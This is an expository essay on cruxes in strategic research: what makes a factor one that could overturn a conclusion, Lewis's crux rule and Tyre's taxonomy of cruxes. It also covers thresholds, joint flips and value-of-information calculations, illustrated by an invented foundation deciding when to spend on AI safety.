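# Cruxes in strategic research: finding the factors that could overturn a conclusion, and the risk of naming too few

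## Strategic research and why its conclusions are hard to check

Strategic research is research on how best to achieve a large goal, such as lowering the risk of human extinction or making the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence go well. It produces recommendations about questions such as which danger to work on first, when to spend money, and whether to press for a law now or wait. Companies and governments also do it, but the most explicit accounts come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from researchers close to the movement who study humanity's long-term future.

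Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson wrote one such account for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies how to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. They define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and place it between values research and tactics research. Values research, which is roughly ethics, is about what to want, and it supplies the goal. Strategy research takes that goal as given and looks for a plan, and tactics research covers how to carry out the plan. If the goal is to minimise existential risk, a strategic question is how to divide resources among the different risks. If the resulting plan includes easing the competition around human-level AI, a tactical question is how to build trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI.

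Rozendal and colleagues admit that the line between strategy and tactics is blurry, and strategic work also depends on a lot of fact-finding. For example, a rule for dividing money by the size of each risk can't be applied until someone has estimated the sizes. No one can really opt out of strategy, because people who skip it still act on an unexamined picture of how the world works. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of believing that when something seems important, one should persuade influential people of its importance.

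A follow-up from the same organisation, *Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020), splits the work into four parts. The first is mapping the space, which means listing the possible actions and their possible consequences. The second is combining and ordering those actions into strategies, the third is modelling what each strategy would cause, and the fourth is choosing among them. The order matters because researchers can only model and compare what someone has listed. For instance, a group planning outreach to national security officials needs to have noticed that overly dramatic outreach could make officials take later approaches less seriously.

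The related word "macrostrategy" is most closely associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research group at Oxford whose founding director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his talk *Macrostrategy*, Bostrom (2016) used the word for the problem of maximising the expected value of the long-term consequences of present actions. The institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page described the task as investigating "crucial considerations", Bostrom's term for ideas that would force a major change of direction rather than a minor adjustment. Zershaaneh Qureshi, writing in 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* in April 2026, uses the word more broadly, to include theories of what a good future would be. Convergence Analysis would class much of that as values research. Macrostrategy in this sense is wider than strategic research because it includes such theories, but narrower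 because it always concerns humanity's long-run future. Working out how best to reduce the suffering of farm animals, for example, is strategic research but not macrostrategy. Qureshi guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research related to AI.

Strategic researchers study questions such as when to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and whether to pause on the way. Bostrom (2026) models the timing from a person-affecting standpoint, roughly one that counts what happens to people who exist regardless of the choice, but not the loss of people who would never be born. Under many settings of the model, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, and even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A reader who gives great weight to future generations could well reach a different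 answer from the same facts, so it matters that strategic research takes its goal from elsewhere.

Another question is whether to concentrate on averting catastrophe at all. The philosopher William MacAskill's "Better Futures" essays of August 2025, which appear in Forethought's *Our research*, explore the complementary aim of improving the futures in which humanity survives. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI.)

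People have also put numbers on when donors should spend their money. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool for calculating spending schedules and tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing risks from AI, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending at the time was at most 3%. In 2026, by contrast, MacAskill argued in a Forethought podcast episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, rather than before it. Manifund's reply that August, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, puts his figure for a large donor at about 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the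 end of 2029, and argues for 30–50%. Manifund runs a regranting programme and suggests it as a place to send $100 million, so it has an interest in donors spending sooner. Still, its staff had read MacAskill's draft, and the share they recommend is six to ten times his.

### Why feedback is scarce

Suppose a donor follows one of these two recommendations. By the time anyone knows whether the timing was right, the money has been spent, and with no control group, the donor can't see what the other schedule would have achieved.

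Conclusions in strategic research are hard to check partly because, as 80,000 Hours points out, the AI systems and political dynamics that macrostrategy researchers theorise about often do not exist yet, so there is nothing to compare a conclusion with. Rozendal and colleagues note that it is also hard, even after a strategic project has ended, to connect anything that happened in the world to that particular piece of research. In the discussion under their post, they contrast this with companies, which can use profit to judge whether a strategy is working.

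Trying out a strategy teaches people things that reading can't. For example, they have to talk to policymakers to learn how receptive policymakers are. But acting while the strategy is still uncertain can do damage. Rozendal and colleagues worry that approaching the wrong officials, or approaching the right ones badly, could make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously, and such mistakes can be hard to undo.

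80,000 Hours appeals to the field's record to some extent, noting that researchers such as Carl Shulman and Bostrom pioneered the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and that AI welfare is now on the agenda at the AI company Anthropic. This is good evidence that strategic research can influence people, but much weaker evidence that the research was right, because an organisation can adopt a mistaken idea as readily as a sound one.

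Forecasting skill might be a better substitute, since people who predict the next few years unusually well may also deserve more trust about the next century. Partly to test this, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions in 2022 from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results, which cover the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of views about extinction, so a donor cannot settle a long-range dispute by siding with the better forecasters.

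This is a fairly weak test because it has only 38 questions, and on many of them the best prediction was that little would change. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. They also often missed the changes that did happen. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, after many of the decisions that better forecasts might have informed.

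People also tend to defer to successful technical researchers. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Neel Nanda argues that they defer too much, and uses himself as the example. He works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and audiences at his talks keep asking him whether the work will really help to make AI safe. Nanda considers a good research record only weak evidence of good strategic judgement. His main reason is that researchers in an empirical science get regular feedback from experiments, and some people do well with that feedback but much worse without it. They form a bad view of the big picture and never drop it, because they never see enough evidence to change their minds.

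Nanda's second reason is that strategy requires knowledge that nobody selects technical researchers for. Strategists have to consider whether governments will launch a Manhattan Project for AI, how much extra cost companies will accept for safety, and whether the greatest danger is loss of control, misuse, accident, or something everyone has missed. Skill at writing fast code doesn't help answer these questions. Technical knowledge does matter up to a point, since a strategist has to notice when a claim about the technology is confused. Nanda also grants that repeated ground-breaking research is better evidence than ordinary good research, though mainly of an ability to pursue ambitious goals rather than to pick the goals that will matter.

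His argument is based on experience, not data, and it probably applies most to fields like his own, where experiments are quick. Historians and political scientists are more used to slow and ambiguous evidence. But his argument fits the tournament results well enough, and neither gives readers much reason to accept a strategic conclusion just because its author has succeeded in other work.

*Which questions can't we punt?* argues for postponing many hard strategic questions. It predicts that AI will eventually multiply the capacity for strategic research, perhaps a hundredfold in about five years (the guessed range is 1.5 to 15 years), so researchers today should concentrate on decisions that fall before then. A commenter objected that this help might not arrive in time. If there is a 50% chance that it does, the expected value of working on a late-stage question now falls only by about half,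 so a question more than twice as important as the alternatives could still be worth working on first. At 90%, the value falls about tenfold, which is a large reduction but does not rule a question out. Either way, some decisions must be made before the help arrives, and they will rest on reasoning that no result has confirmed.

### What a crux is, and why a reader wants a list

A crux is a factor that would change the conclusion if it turned out otherwise. Many considerations in a strategic report are not cruxes, because they can be true and make the conclusion slightly more or less likely without changing the recommendation.

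Readers cannot check a strategic recommendation against results, so they have to judge its reasoning, and in forty pages of argument it is often hard to tell which parts the conclusion depends on most. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2017 guide for the grantmaker then known as the Open Philanthropy Project, writes that readers want to know how a report should change their views, which depends partly on what could change the author's mind. He therefore advises writers to indicate early on which considerations matter most, and he faults one of his own earlier reports, on carbohydrates and obesity, for not making clear that randomised trials had played the largest role in its conclusions.

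US intelligence agencies, which also advise on events that have not happened yet, ask something similar of their analysts. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), says that analysts should openly state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument and explain how their judgments would be affected if it proved wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change those judgments. This comes close to asking for a list of cruxes and ways to monitor them.

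Such a list lets readers who disagree with one input substitute their own and see whether the advice still holds. It also shows what is worth investigating next and can show where two opponents disagree. For example, Manifund agrees with MacAskill that investments in AI could bring very high returns over the next few years, but objects that other donors hold AI stocks too. A donor who gives $1 billion today might supply half of that year's philanthropic funding. If everyone's holdings grow tenfold first, the same donor gives $10 billion into a pool of a trillion a year, which is 1% of it. If a donor's impact depends on that share, as Manifund's simple model assumes, the two sides disagree less about how fast money will grow than about what a dollar will buy later.

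### A foundation with $10 million

A much simpler version of the same decision shows how this works in numbers. A foundation has $10 million for AI safety research. It can spend the money now, or it can invest all of it for five years and spend it then. Count each dollar spent now as worth 1. Each dollar held back is worth

g(1 − t)k

where the letters stand for three factors:

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
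|---|---|---|
| g | how much the investment grows in five years | 1.4 |
| t | the chance that the money comes too late to help | 0.4 |
| k | the quality of later opportunities relative to today's | 1.0 |

With growth of 1.4, the $10 million becomes $14 million. There is a 60% chance that it arrives in time, and the formula gives no value to money that arrives too late, so the expected useful amount is $8.4 million. Later opportunities are exactly as good as today's, so k is 1.0. Waiting is worth 1.4 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.84 per dollar, compared with 1 for spending now, so by this analysis the money should be spent now.

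The numbers are invented for illustration. A 1.4-fold return over five years, or about 7% a year, is far below the 10- to 100-fold returns described as plausible on Forethought's podcast for a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously. The structure is more realistic. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly separates the probability of each arrival date for advanced AI from how much good a given strategy would do if that date were correct.

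If the foundation learned that its money could not come too late, t would be 0, waiting would be worth 1.4, and the recommendation would reverse. The chance of being too late is therefore a crux of this analysis. If the foundation learned instead that its investments would grow by a factor of 1.5 rather than 1.4, waiting would be worth 0.90 and the recommendation would stand. The formula omits the organisations that early grants help to start and what a foundation learns from practice at giving, both of which Manifund counts as reasons to spend sooner.

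## What makes a factor a crux

Strategic researchers took the word "crux" from a method for handling disagreements between two people. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, was teaching the method as "double crux" by 2015. CFAR instructor Sabien (2017) explained it in *Double crux* with a disagreement about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. The two people look for another claim they disagree about that would settle the uniform question for both of them. One might favour uniforms because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. If the other doubts this, and each would switch sides on uniforms after changing their mind about it, the claim is a double crux. Their disagreement is then about something a study could answer.

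Eli Tyre gives a deliberately silly example in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*. Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea because it causes cancer, while Alex thinks more people should drink it. A facilitator checks that they have understood Barbra's reason, then asks whether she would be fine with tea if it didn't cause cancer. She would, so the claim that tea causes cancer is a crux for her. Alex doesn't believe the claim, but he tells the facilitator that he would turn against tea if he did. The claim is therefore a double crux, and they can repeat the process to find out why they disagree about it.

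Double cruxes are harder to find in real conversations. In practice sessions at the workshops, 49% of 124 participants said that they and their partner had found one in about 20 minutes. The share could easily be lower elsewhere, because these participants had picked their own topics and had staff nearby to help, and many had paid to attend.

Double crux requires the same claim to be crucial for both people, and often it isn't. Gregory Lewis, a critic of the method, had a bet with Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, was doing good research. The result was a crux only for Lewis, who expected that losing would substantially change his view of the institute's work. He saw no reason to expect the same of Shulman, who might lose and still think well of the institute on other grounds.

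Tyre thought that the greatest value of the double crux class was that it spread the word "crux", and most people who use the word today are asking about a single person's cruxes. EA Forum's *Crux*, an entry in the wiki of effective altruism's main discussion site, defines a person's crux for a view as any belief such that, if they stopped holding it, they would no longer hold the view. For example, someone might work on AI safety because they expect AI to transform the world within a few decades, and might move to another problem if they stopped expecting this.

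Writers also attach cruxes to published conclusions. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, keeps a record of forum posts from April 2023 to April 2026 in which writers state a crux or say what would change their minds.

### The crux rule

Under Lewis's strict definition, C is a crux for B if a person who did not believe C would not believe B. He used this definition to derive a limit on confidence, which he called the crux rule.

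1. If C is false, then B is false.
2. So if B is true, then C is true.
3. So B cannot be more probable than C, or in symbols, P(B) ≤ P(C).

The last step holds because C is true whenever B is, and may also be true when B isn't.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that raising taxes would be bad. They say their crux is that it would cause a recession, which they think is 60% likely. By their own account, raising taxes would not be bad if there were no recession, so they can be at most 60% sure that it would be bad, which contradicts their 90%.

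A belief with several cruxes can be no more probable than the least probable of them, and usually must be less probable, because all of them must hold. If three independent cruxes are each 80% likely, the belief can be at most about 51% likely.

The derivation has a gap, though, because the definition is about what a person would believe, while step 1 is about what is true. Someone who learned that there would be no recession might stop believing that the tax rise was bad but still give it a 45% chance of being bad for some other reason. If "believing" a claim means thinking it more than 50% likely, then our tax opponent, who gives a recession a 60% chance, can consistently be at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% confident that the tax rise is bad. So 90% is still too high, but 75% is consistent, even though it breaks Lewis's rule. On this reading, the limit is halfway between the probability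 of the crux and 100%.

Recommendations need even more care, because an author who is "80% confident that we should spend now" could mean either that spending now will turn out better or that it is the better choice given what we know today. The crux rule limits only the first claim. The foundation with $10 million thought there was a 40% chance that money it held back would come too late. Spending now will turn out better only if that happens, so the foundation should be only 40% sure that it will, as the crux rule requires. But it can be very sure that it *should* spend now, because waiting is worth only 0.84 per dollar on average.

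### Cruxes and strong considerations

Lewis defines a consideration more loosely than a crux. X is a consideration for B if believing X makes one more confident of B. His example is an atheist who regards the argument from evil (that a good God would not allow so much suffering) as the best reason for atheism. The atheist can be more confident of atheism than of that argument, because many other considerations also favour atheism. This difference in confidence would break the rule if the argument were a crux.

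Lewis suspected that most of what people call cruxes are, like the argument from evil, strong considerations that could fail without changing anyone's mind. To test this, he proposed asking people who are good at finding cruxes for some of their beliefs and the cruxes behind them, and then asking how probable they think each one is. If the cruxes are real, nobody should be more confident of a belief than of its crux. Lewis predicted that more than a quarter of cases would break this rule, and he offered to bet on it at 5 to 1. One of the workshop staff replied that they couldn't collect such data at the time, and that he wasn't sure he disagreed with the prediction.

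A simple count would be somewhat unfair to the people taking the test. Some would break the rule because they meant "I would stop believing B" rather than "B would certainly be false", and others because they are careless with probabilities. Counting only beliefs above the halfway limit would solve the first problem but not the second.

Another reply to Lewis was that the idea still works when no crux exists. Someone with twelve reasons for ordering pizza, none of them decisive, can still say which one would most change the odds of ordering it if that reason turned out to be wrong. Lewis agreed that this is worth doing but said it isn't looking for cruxes. He is right to insist on the difference for readers of strategic research, because advice may survive the failure of its author's strongest consideration but not the failure of a crux.

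Published definitions often don't clearly separate a crux from any other serious consideration. In *Crux*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, Bensinger, Raemon and gjm call C a crux for a belief B if changing one's mind about C would change it "a lot" about B. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the workshop handbook, Sabien looks for underlying beliefs that could change the main one. Almost any serious consideration could do that, so under the handbook's wording "crux" and "consideration" mean nearly the same thing.

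Tyre answered Lewis more ambitiously, accepting that thoughtful people usually have many reasons for a belief but arguing that they can still have a single crux. His example is his belief that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, which is supported by textbooks, school experiments and the general reliability of science. If he learned that he was on the Moon, all of these reasons would become irrelevant at once, even though the textbooks would still be right about Earth.

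Tyre thinks that in many stubborn disagreements, two people agree about the evidence but not about which evidence matters. He describes someone who accepts every fact about the damage from global warming but still sees no point in cutting emissions. This person expects the damage to get so bad that only geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) will help. More evidence of damage can't change their mind, because they already assume the worst.

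The Moon example is consistent with Lewis's rule, because "I am on Earth" is a real crux and nobody should be surer that objects around them fall at Earth's rate than that they are on Earth. But the example weakens his inference that a belief with many supporting reasons has no crux. A strategic report might give six separate reasons to expect that a national law would make AI safer, and all six could assume that the companies the law covers won't move abroad. Authors are especially likely to leave out such an assumption because they and their opponents both take it for granted. People still disagree about how many cruxes a typical belief has once such assumptions are counted.

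### Kinds of crux

In *A taxonomy of Cruxes*, Tyre distinguishes several kinds of crux that people tend to confuse. Some can change a conclusion alone, and others only in combination. Suppose an adviser opposes an international pause on training the largest AI models because she thinks that rival countries wouldn't join and that nobody could verify compliance. Either reason is enough for her, so she would change her mind only if she learned that she was wrong about both. Tyre calls the two reasons together a conjunctive crux. A reversal that happens only when several factors change together is a joint flip. Her colleague supports the pause because he thinks that rivals would join and that inspectors could verify compliance. He needs both to be true, so the same two factors are separate cruxes for him.

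This accounts for some of the cases that Lewis expected to break his rule. If the adviser thinks each of her two reasons is 60% likely to be right, and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. She can be 84% sure that the pause is a bad idea without being more than 60% sure of any single reason. The rule applies here to the combined claim that at least one of her reasons holds.

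People can combine their reasons wrongly when looking for a crux. *Death by a Single Cut* recommends putting all of one's data behind the single argument that works best as a crux. A commenter objected with an example in which Albert has told him about converting to Christianity, and their friend Beth has confirmed that Albert told her too. "Albert and Beth both told me" sounds like a crux but isn't one, because if only one of them had told him, the statement would be false but he would still believe that Albert had converted. "At least one of them told me" would be much closer to a crux.

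Tyre writes that combinations of two parts are common, three are less so, and ten are implausible, because people can't keep that many in mind and the parts usually depend on some shared assumption. If the adviser's two reasons both come from the belief that the US and China will never trust each other, they will tend to fail together, and 84% is too high. CFAR accepted longer combinations, and told people who had "something like eight co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough, to say so and carry on.

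Some cruxes, which Tyre calls monodirectional, would settle a decision only if they turned out one way. Suppose a charity is considering whether to lobby for an AI law, and its lawyer warns that it would lose its charitable status if it did. If the lawyer is right, the charity won't lobby, but if the lawyer is wrong, it still can't decide, because it doesn't know whether lobbying would work. By contrast, the question of whether later money would arrive in time is bidirectional for the foundation with $10 million, because either answer would settle when to spend.

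A crux may work in only one direction, though a reader who sees it on a list can easily assume that it works in both. Sabien's account of double crux encourages this assumption, because it describes two people agreeing that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. Tyre requires only that each person be ready to switch sides if they change their current view of B. In the charity example, a supporter of lobbying who trusted the lawyer's critics would switch if the lawyer proved right, but an opponent with other doubts about lobbying might not switch if the lawyer proved wrong, so the two would not have a double crux.

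Tyre also distinguishes the reasons that produced a belief from the observations that would test it. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI companies will break their voluntary safety commitments once these become expensive, because competitors would overtake any company that kept them. The point about competitors is a causal crux, since it is why she holds the belief. Suppose she would also change her mind if a leading company delayed a profitable product for six months to keep a commitment. This is an evidential crux, because such a delay would be strong evidence against her belief, even though the lack of one isn't why she holds it.

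Both kinds fit the strict definition, but they differ in how much a person learns when one fails. If the researcher found that competitors don't overtake careful companies, her reason would be gone and she would know what to correct. If she saw the six-month delay, her original argument would still look sound, and she would have to work out what was wrong with it. A commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* makes this point, and adds a case in which the belief and the supposed crux both come from a third belief. Changing one's mind about the crux then shows that something further back in the reasoning is wrong, but not what it is. The test case may also be unrepresentative, as Tyre acknowledges, since one careful company doesn't prove that the others are careful.

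Evidential cruxes are still valuable in a field with so little feedback, because they give people something to watch for. Under the US intelligence directive on analytic standards, analysts should identify linchpin assumptions and signs that would change a judgment, which roughly match the two kinds of crux.

Finally, some claims seem like cruxes but can't change the conclusion. Tyre's example is the claim that school uniforms eat people. A strategic example is the claim that a pause on AI training would start a nuclear war. This is a real, if remote, crux for the colleague who supports the pause, because he would drop his support if he came to believe it. The adviser already opposes the pause without expecting a war, so believing the claim would only make her oppose it more firmly. Assuring either of them that a pause would *not* start a war wouldn't change their position. Only one of these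 four combinations can change anyone's mind, and Tyre calls the others pseudo-cruxes. They can make a list of cruxes look longer than it is. For example, a report against the pause could name the risk of war as a crux, even though no answer to that question would reverse its recommendation.

Some real cruxes are of little use. Bensinger and colleagues' entry lists "I'm not dreaming" among the cruxes for "it's raining", which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Others only restate the conclusion. When a participant in one of Tyre's practice sessions discussed whether advertising is bad on the whole, the crux that emerged was how bad its bad parts are. A useful crux must be a factor that could realistically turn out otherwise and that someone can investigate without first settling the original question.

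### A looser use of the word

In *Cruxes Decide Future Value*, Jordan Arel uses "crux" differently, to mean any factor that determines a significant part of how valuable the future will be. Arel treats it as a synonym for Bostrom's "crucial consideration". Whether humanity goes extinct is the classic example. Arel calls a group of cruxes primary if getting them right would be enough to get all the others right too, and secondary if people can safely leave them for later. The two primary cruxes at the highest level are whether humanity prevents existential catastrophes and whether it reaches "deep reflection", a state in which it has thought through all the cruxes and is likely to act on its conclusions.

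This reverses the strict definition, in which a crux is necessary for a belief. Arel's primary cruxes are together sufficient for a good outcome, and Arel doubts that any is strictly necessary, except perhaps avoiding catastrophe. For instance, slowing AI development might be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, and so might using AI of nearly human ability to control slightly stronger AI, then repeating the process. If either would be enough, a plan that includes both could still work if one failed.

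A factor can also be a crux in one sense and not in the other. Human extinction would greatly affect the value of the future, but considering it doesn't help a foundation choose between two grants that would reduce its risk equally. Whether grants will be much better in five years than they are today has almost no effect on the value of the future, but it could reverse the foundation's decision about when to spend.

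From here on, "crux" has the stricter meaning used in the foundation example. Like Lewis's definition, it is conditional, but it applies to the conclusion of an analysis rather than to a person's beliefs. The factor can be a quantity, such as a growth rate, or a claim that is true or false. The conclusion also counts as changed if the analysis no longer supports the recommended option but doesn't yet support another, as when the charity finds that its lawyer was wrong.

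People can report only the cruxes they know about, but an analysis can also depend on factors its author never considered. The foundation's formula has no term for what other donors will do. If another donor were about to pay for the same projects this year, a dollar spent now might achieve very little, and waiting could be the better choice. The other donor's plans are an omitted crux, unlike the chance of being too late, which is a named crux because it appears in the analysis.

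## How much a factor must change to flip a conclusion

A reader who knows only that the chance of being too late is a crux can't tell how far it would have to fall before the foundation should wait. For that, the reader needs its threshold value, the value at which the preferred option changes while everything else stays fixed. To find it, set the worth of waiting equal to the worth of spending now and solve for the factor. For the chance of being too late, t:

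1.4 × (1 − t) × 1.0 = 1, so t = 1 − 1/1.4 ≈ 0.286

The same method works for growth and for the quality of later opportunities.

| Factor | Current value | Waiting wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| g, growth over five years | 1.4 | above 1.67 |
| t, chance of being too late | 0.4 | below 0.286 |
| k, quality of later opportunities | 1.0 | above 1.19 |

The formula multiplies growth by quality, so raising the result from 0.84 to 1 takes a 19% increase in either factor alone. But the foundation probably knows much more about growth than about quality. Growth of 1.67 would take a return of about 11% a year instead of 7%, and the foundation can compare that with a long record of past returns. Nobody keeps such a record for the quality of grant opportunities, so the foundation's estimate of k could easily be wrong by 19% without anyone noticing.

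Whether a factor is a crux therefore depends on both its threshold and the values it might realistically take. Suppose the foundation's advisers are confident that growth will be between 1.2 and 1.6. Waiting is then worth between 0.72 and 0.96, so it is never the better choice, and growth is not a crux even though it changes the result a lot. Suppose they also think t is between 0.25 and 0.40. Varying t over this range changes the result slightly less, from 1.05 to 0.84, but the range includes the threshold. An analyst who ranked factors by how much they change the result would study growth first and learn nothing that could change the decision.

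Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, describe the same problem in choosing among three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the repository within a million years. Some factors could change this probability a lot without changing which site was best, while others with smaller effects might be more likely to change the choice.

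The advisers' range for growth is an assumption. With the tenfold return described as plausible on Forethought's podcast, waiting would be worth 6 per dollar, and growth would be the most obvious crux. A list of thresholds is much more useful if the author also gives the range they consider realistic for each factor.

Claims that are either true or false also have thresholds, which are probabilities. Suppose that a dollar spent now would achieve nothing if the other donor, the crux that the foundation omitted, were about to pay for the same projects. If the probability of this is r, spending now is worth 1 − r, and waiting is better once r exceeds 0.16. So the foundation could think that the other donor probably won't act and still have good reason to wait.

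### Flips that take two changes

Suppose the foundation tests a slightly lower chance of being too late, 0.35 instead of 0.40. Waiting rises from 0.84 to 0.91 per dollar, which is still less than 1. It puts t back to 0.40 and tries slightly better later opportunities, with k at 1.12, and waiting is worth 0.94. Neither change flips the recommendation, but both together do:

1.4 × 0.65 × 1.12 ≈ 1.02

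This is a joint flip. Waiting was 0.16 short of spending now, and the two changes add about 0.07 and 0.10, which together are just enough to put waiting ahead.

Changing one factor at a time misses this because each threshold holds only while the other factors stay at their current values. When t is 0.35, the threshold for k is 1.10 rather than 1.19. With growth at 1.4, waiting is the better choice whenever (1 − t)k is above 0.714, and many combinations of small changes meet that condition. Analysts who want to catch such flips have to test combinations of factors. Three factors make only three pairs, but twenty make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

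Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Minimum Specification Perturbation*, measure the smallest number of choices an analyst would have to change before the same data stopped supporting a claim. In their invented example, an analyst finds that a programme has a positive effect, probably between 100 and 600. Adding more control variables changes this range to between −40 and 200, so the effect might be zero. Switching to another statistical method instead gives 80 to 500, which still supports the claim. Making both changes gives −300 to −30, so the programme now seems harmful. Adding the control variables is therefore enough to remove support for the claim, but reversing it takes both changes.

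They also applied the measure to well-known data on a job-training programme, starting from a simple analysis in which training seemed to lower earnings by about $3,800. With 12 combinations of choices, a significant reversal took three changes. When they allowed more options for each choice, making 54 combinations, a single change to the control variables was enough. Adding options can lower the count but can't raise it, because all the old combinations are still available. A count of three therefore shows only that no smaller set of changes is enough among the options considered so far.

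A low count isn't always evidence against the revised answer. Dang and colleagues point out that if the fuller set of control variables is the better one, the change corrects a bias in the original analysis.

### What an answer is worth to a decision

Thresholds don't show how much the foundation would gain by finding out a factor's true value. The value of information does. For a decision, it is the expected result of choosing after learning the factor, minus the expected result of choosing now. In symbols, for a factor X and options a with value u:

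V(X) = E[maxₐ E(u(a) | X)] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

The first term takes the best option for each possible answer and averages over the answers. The second takes the single option that is best on average today.

Suppose the foundation thinks that k is 0.9 with probability 0.8 and 1.4 with probability 0.2. The average is still 1.0, so without further information it should spend now and get 1 per dollar. It could also find out k before deciding:

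1. If k is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.76, so the foundation spends now and gets 1.
2. If k is 1.4, waiting is worth 1.4 × 0.6 × 1.4 ≈ 1.18, so it waits.
3. On average it gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.176 ≈ 1.035.

Learning k is therefore worth about 0.035 per dollar, or $350,000 on a budget of $10 million. The foundation should not pay more than this for a study of later opportunities, however good the study is.

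Statisticians call this quantity the expected value of partial perfect information. It is "partial" because it concerns only some of the unknowns, and "perfect" because it assumes an exact answer. *Value of Information* (2017) credits the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. It also defines the value of a particular dataset, which can't be higher than the value of an exact answer.

A study that can be wrong may be worth much less. Suppose a study of k would point to the correct value 90% of the time. If it pointed to 1.4, the foundation would raise its probability for that value from 20% to about 69%, and waiting would be worth 1.05. Such a study is worth about $120,000. If the study were right 80% of the time, the probability would rise only to 50%, and waiting would be worth 0.97. The foundation would then spend now whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing to this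 decision.

In a larger example from Straub and colleagues, an engineer chooses among three designs for a protection system, which cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The middle design has the lowest expected total of costs and damage. The cost of a failure is uncertain, with a standard deviation a third of its mean, but learning it exactly is worth only about €2,000 because the middle design nearly always remains the best. Learning the strength of the cheapest design is worth €459,000, because the engineer would choose that design if it turned out to be strong enough.

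Joint flips also affect the value of information. Suppose t is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.45, and k is equally likely to be 1.12 or 0.88, independently of t. If the foundation learned only one of them, it would spend now whatever the answer, so neither answer has any value alone. If it learned both, it would have a one in four chance of finding the favourable combination, in which waiting is worth 1.02. Learning both is therefore worth about $48,000, but a foundation that valued each answer separately would investigate neither.

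### What an answer is worth to a forecast

Strategic researchers often want to know how likely something is before they have a particular decision to make. For them the value of information can be the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as entropy. For an event with probability x, entropy in bits is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

It is 1 when the probability is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p. A related question has probability q of being answered yes. The forecast would become p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no. The value of that question is then

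H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to score questions that AI models propose as cruxes. Information theorists call it mutual information. A particular answer can leave the forecaster less certain than before, but the forecaster's average uncertainty over both answers can't increase.

The foundation currently thinks there is a 40% chance that later money will come too late. The table shows three questions relevant to this estimate, again with invented numbers.

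| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Expected fall in entropy | Value to the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do most of the research at a leading AI company within a year? | 25% | 70% | 30% | 0.090 bits | $0 |
| Will the leading AI countries agree to a long pause on training? | 10% | 20% | 42% | 0.015 bits | $120,000 |
| Will a company build superintelligence within three months? | 1% | 90% | 39% | 0.008 bits | $0 |

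For the question about AI research, the entropy at 40% is 0.971 bits. It would be 0.881 bits after either answer, because 70% and 30% are equally far from certainty. The expected fall is therefore 0.971 − 0.25 × 0.881 − 0.75 × 0.881 = 0.090 bits.

A yes to the superintelligence question would move the forecast furthest, but the question has the lowest value because a yes is so unlikely. Likelihood ratios wouldn't reflect this. They compare how probable the evidence is if the event will happen with how probable it is if it won't, but they don't account for the probability of the crux itself, as earlier forecasting research cited by Dai and colleagues noted.

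The best question differs between the last two columns. By entropy, the question about AI research is worth about six times as much as the one about a pause, but it can't affect the foundation's choice. Even if the answer were no, the chance of being too late would be 30%, just above the threshold of 28.6%. A pause agreement would lower that chance to 20%, where waiting is worth 1.12. The entropy measure suits someone who wants a better general picture, or who doesn't yet know which decisions will depend on the forecast. The foundation already knows its options and what each is worth, so it should use the decision version.

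### Possible, likely and knowable in time

When people call a factor crucial, they may mean that it could flip the conclusion, that it probably will, or that someone should investigate it. A factor can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

A factor could flip the conclusion if its realistic range includes the threshold. The probability that it does so is the probability that its value lies beyond the threshold, which is 20% given the foundation's uncertainty about k. Straub and colleagues propose using the probability that learning a factor's value would change the decision as a measure in its own right. This measure is easier to explain than the value of information.

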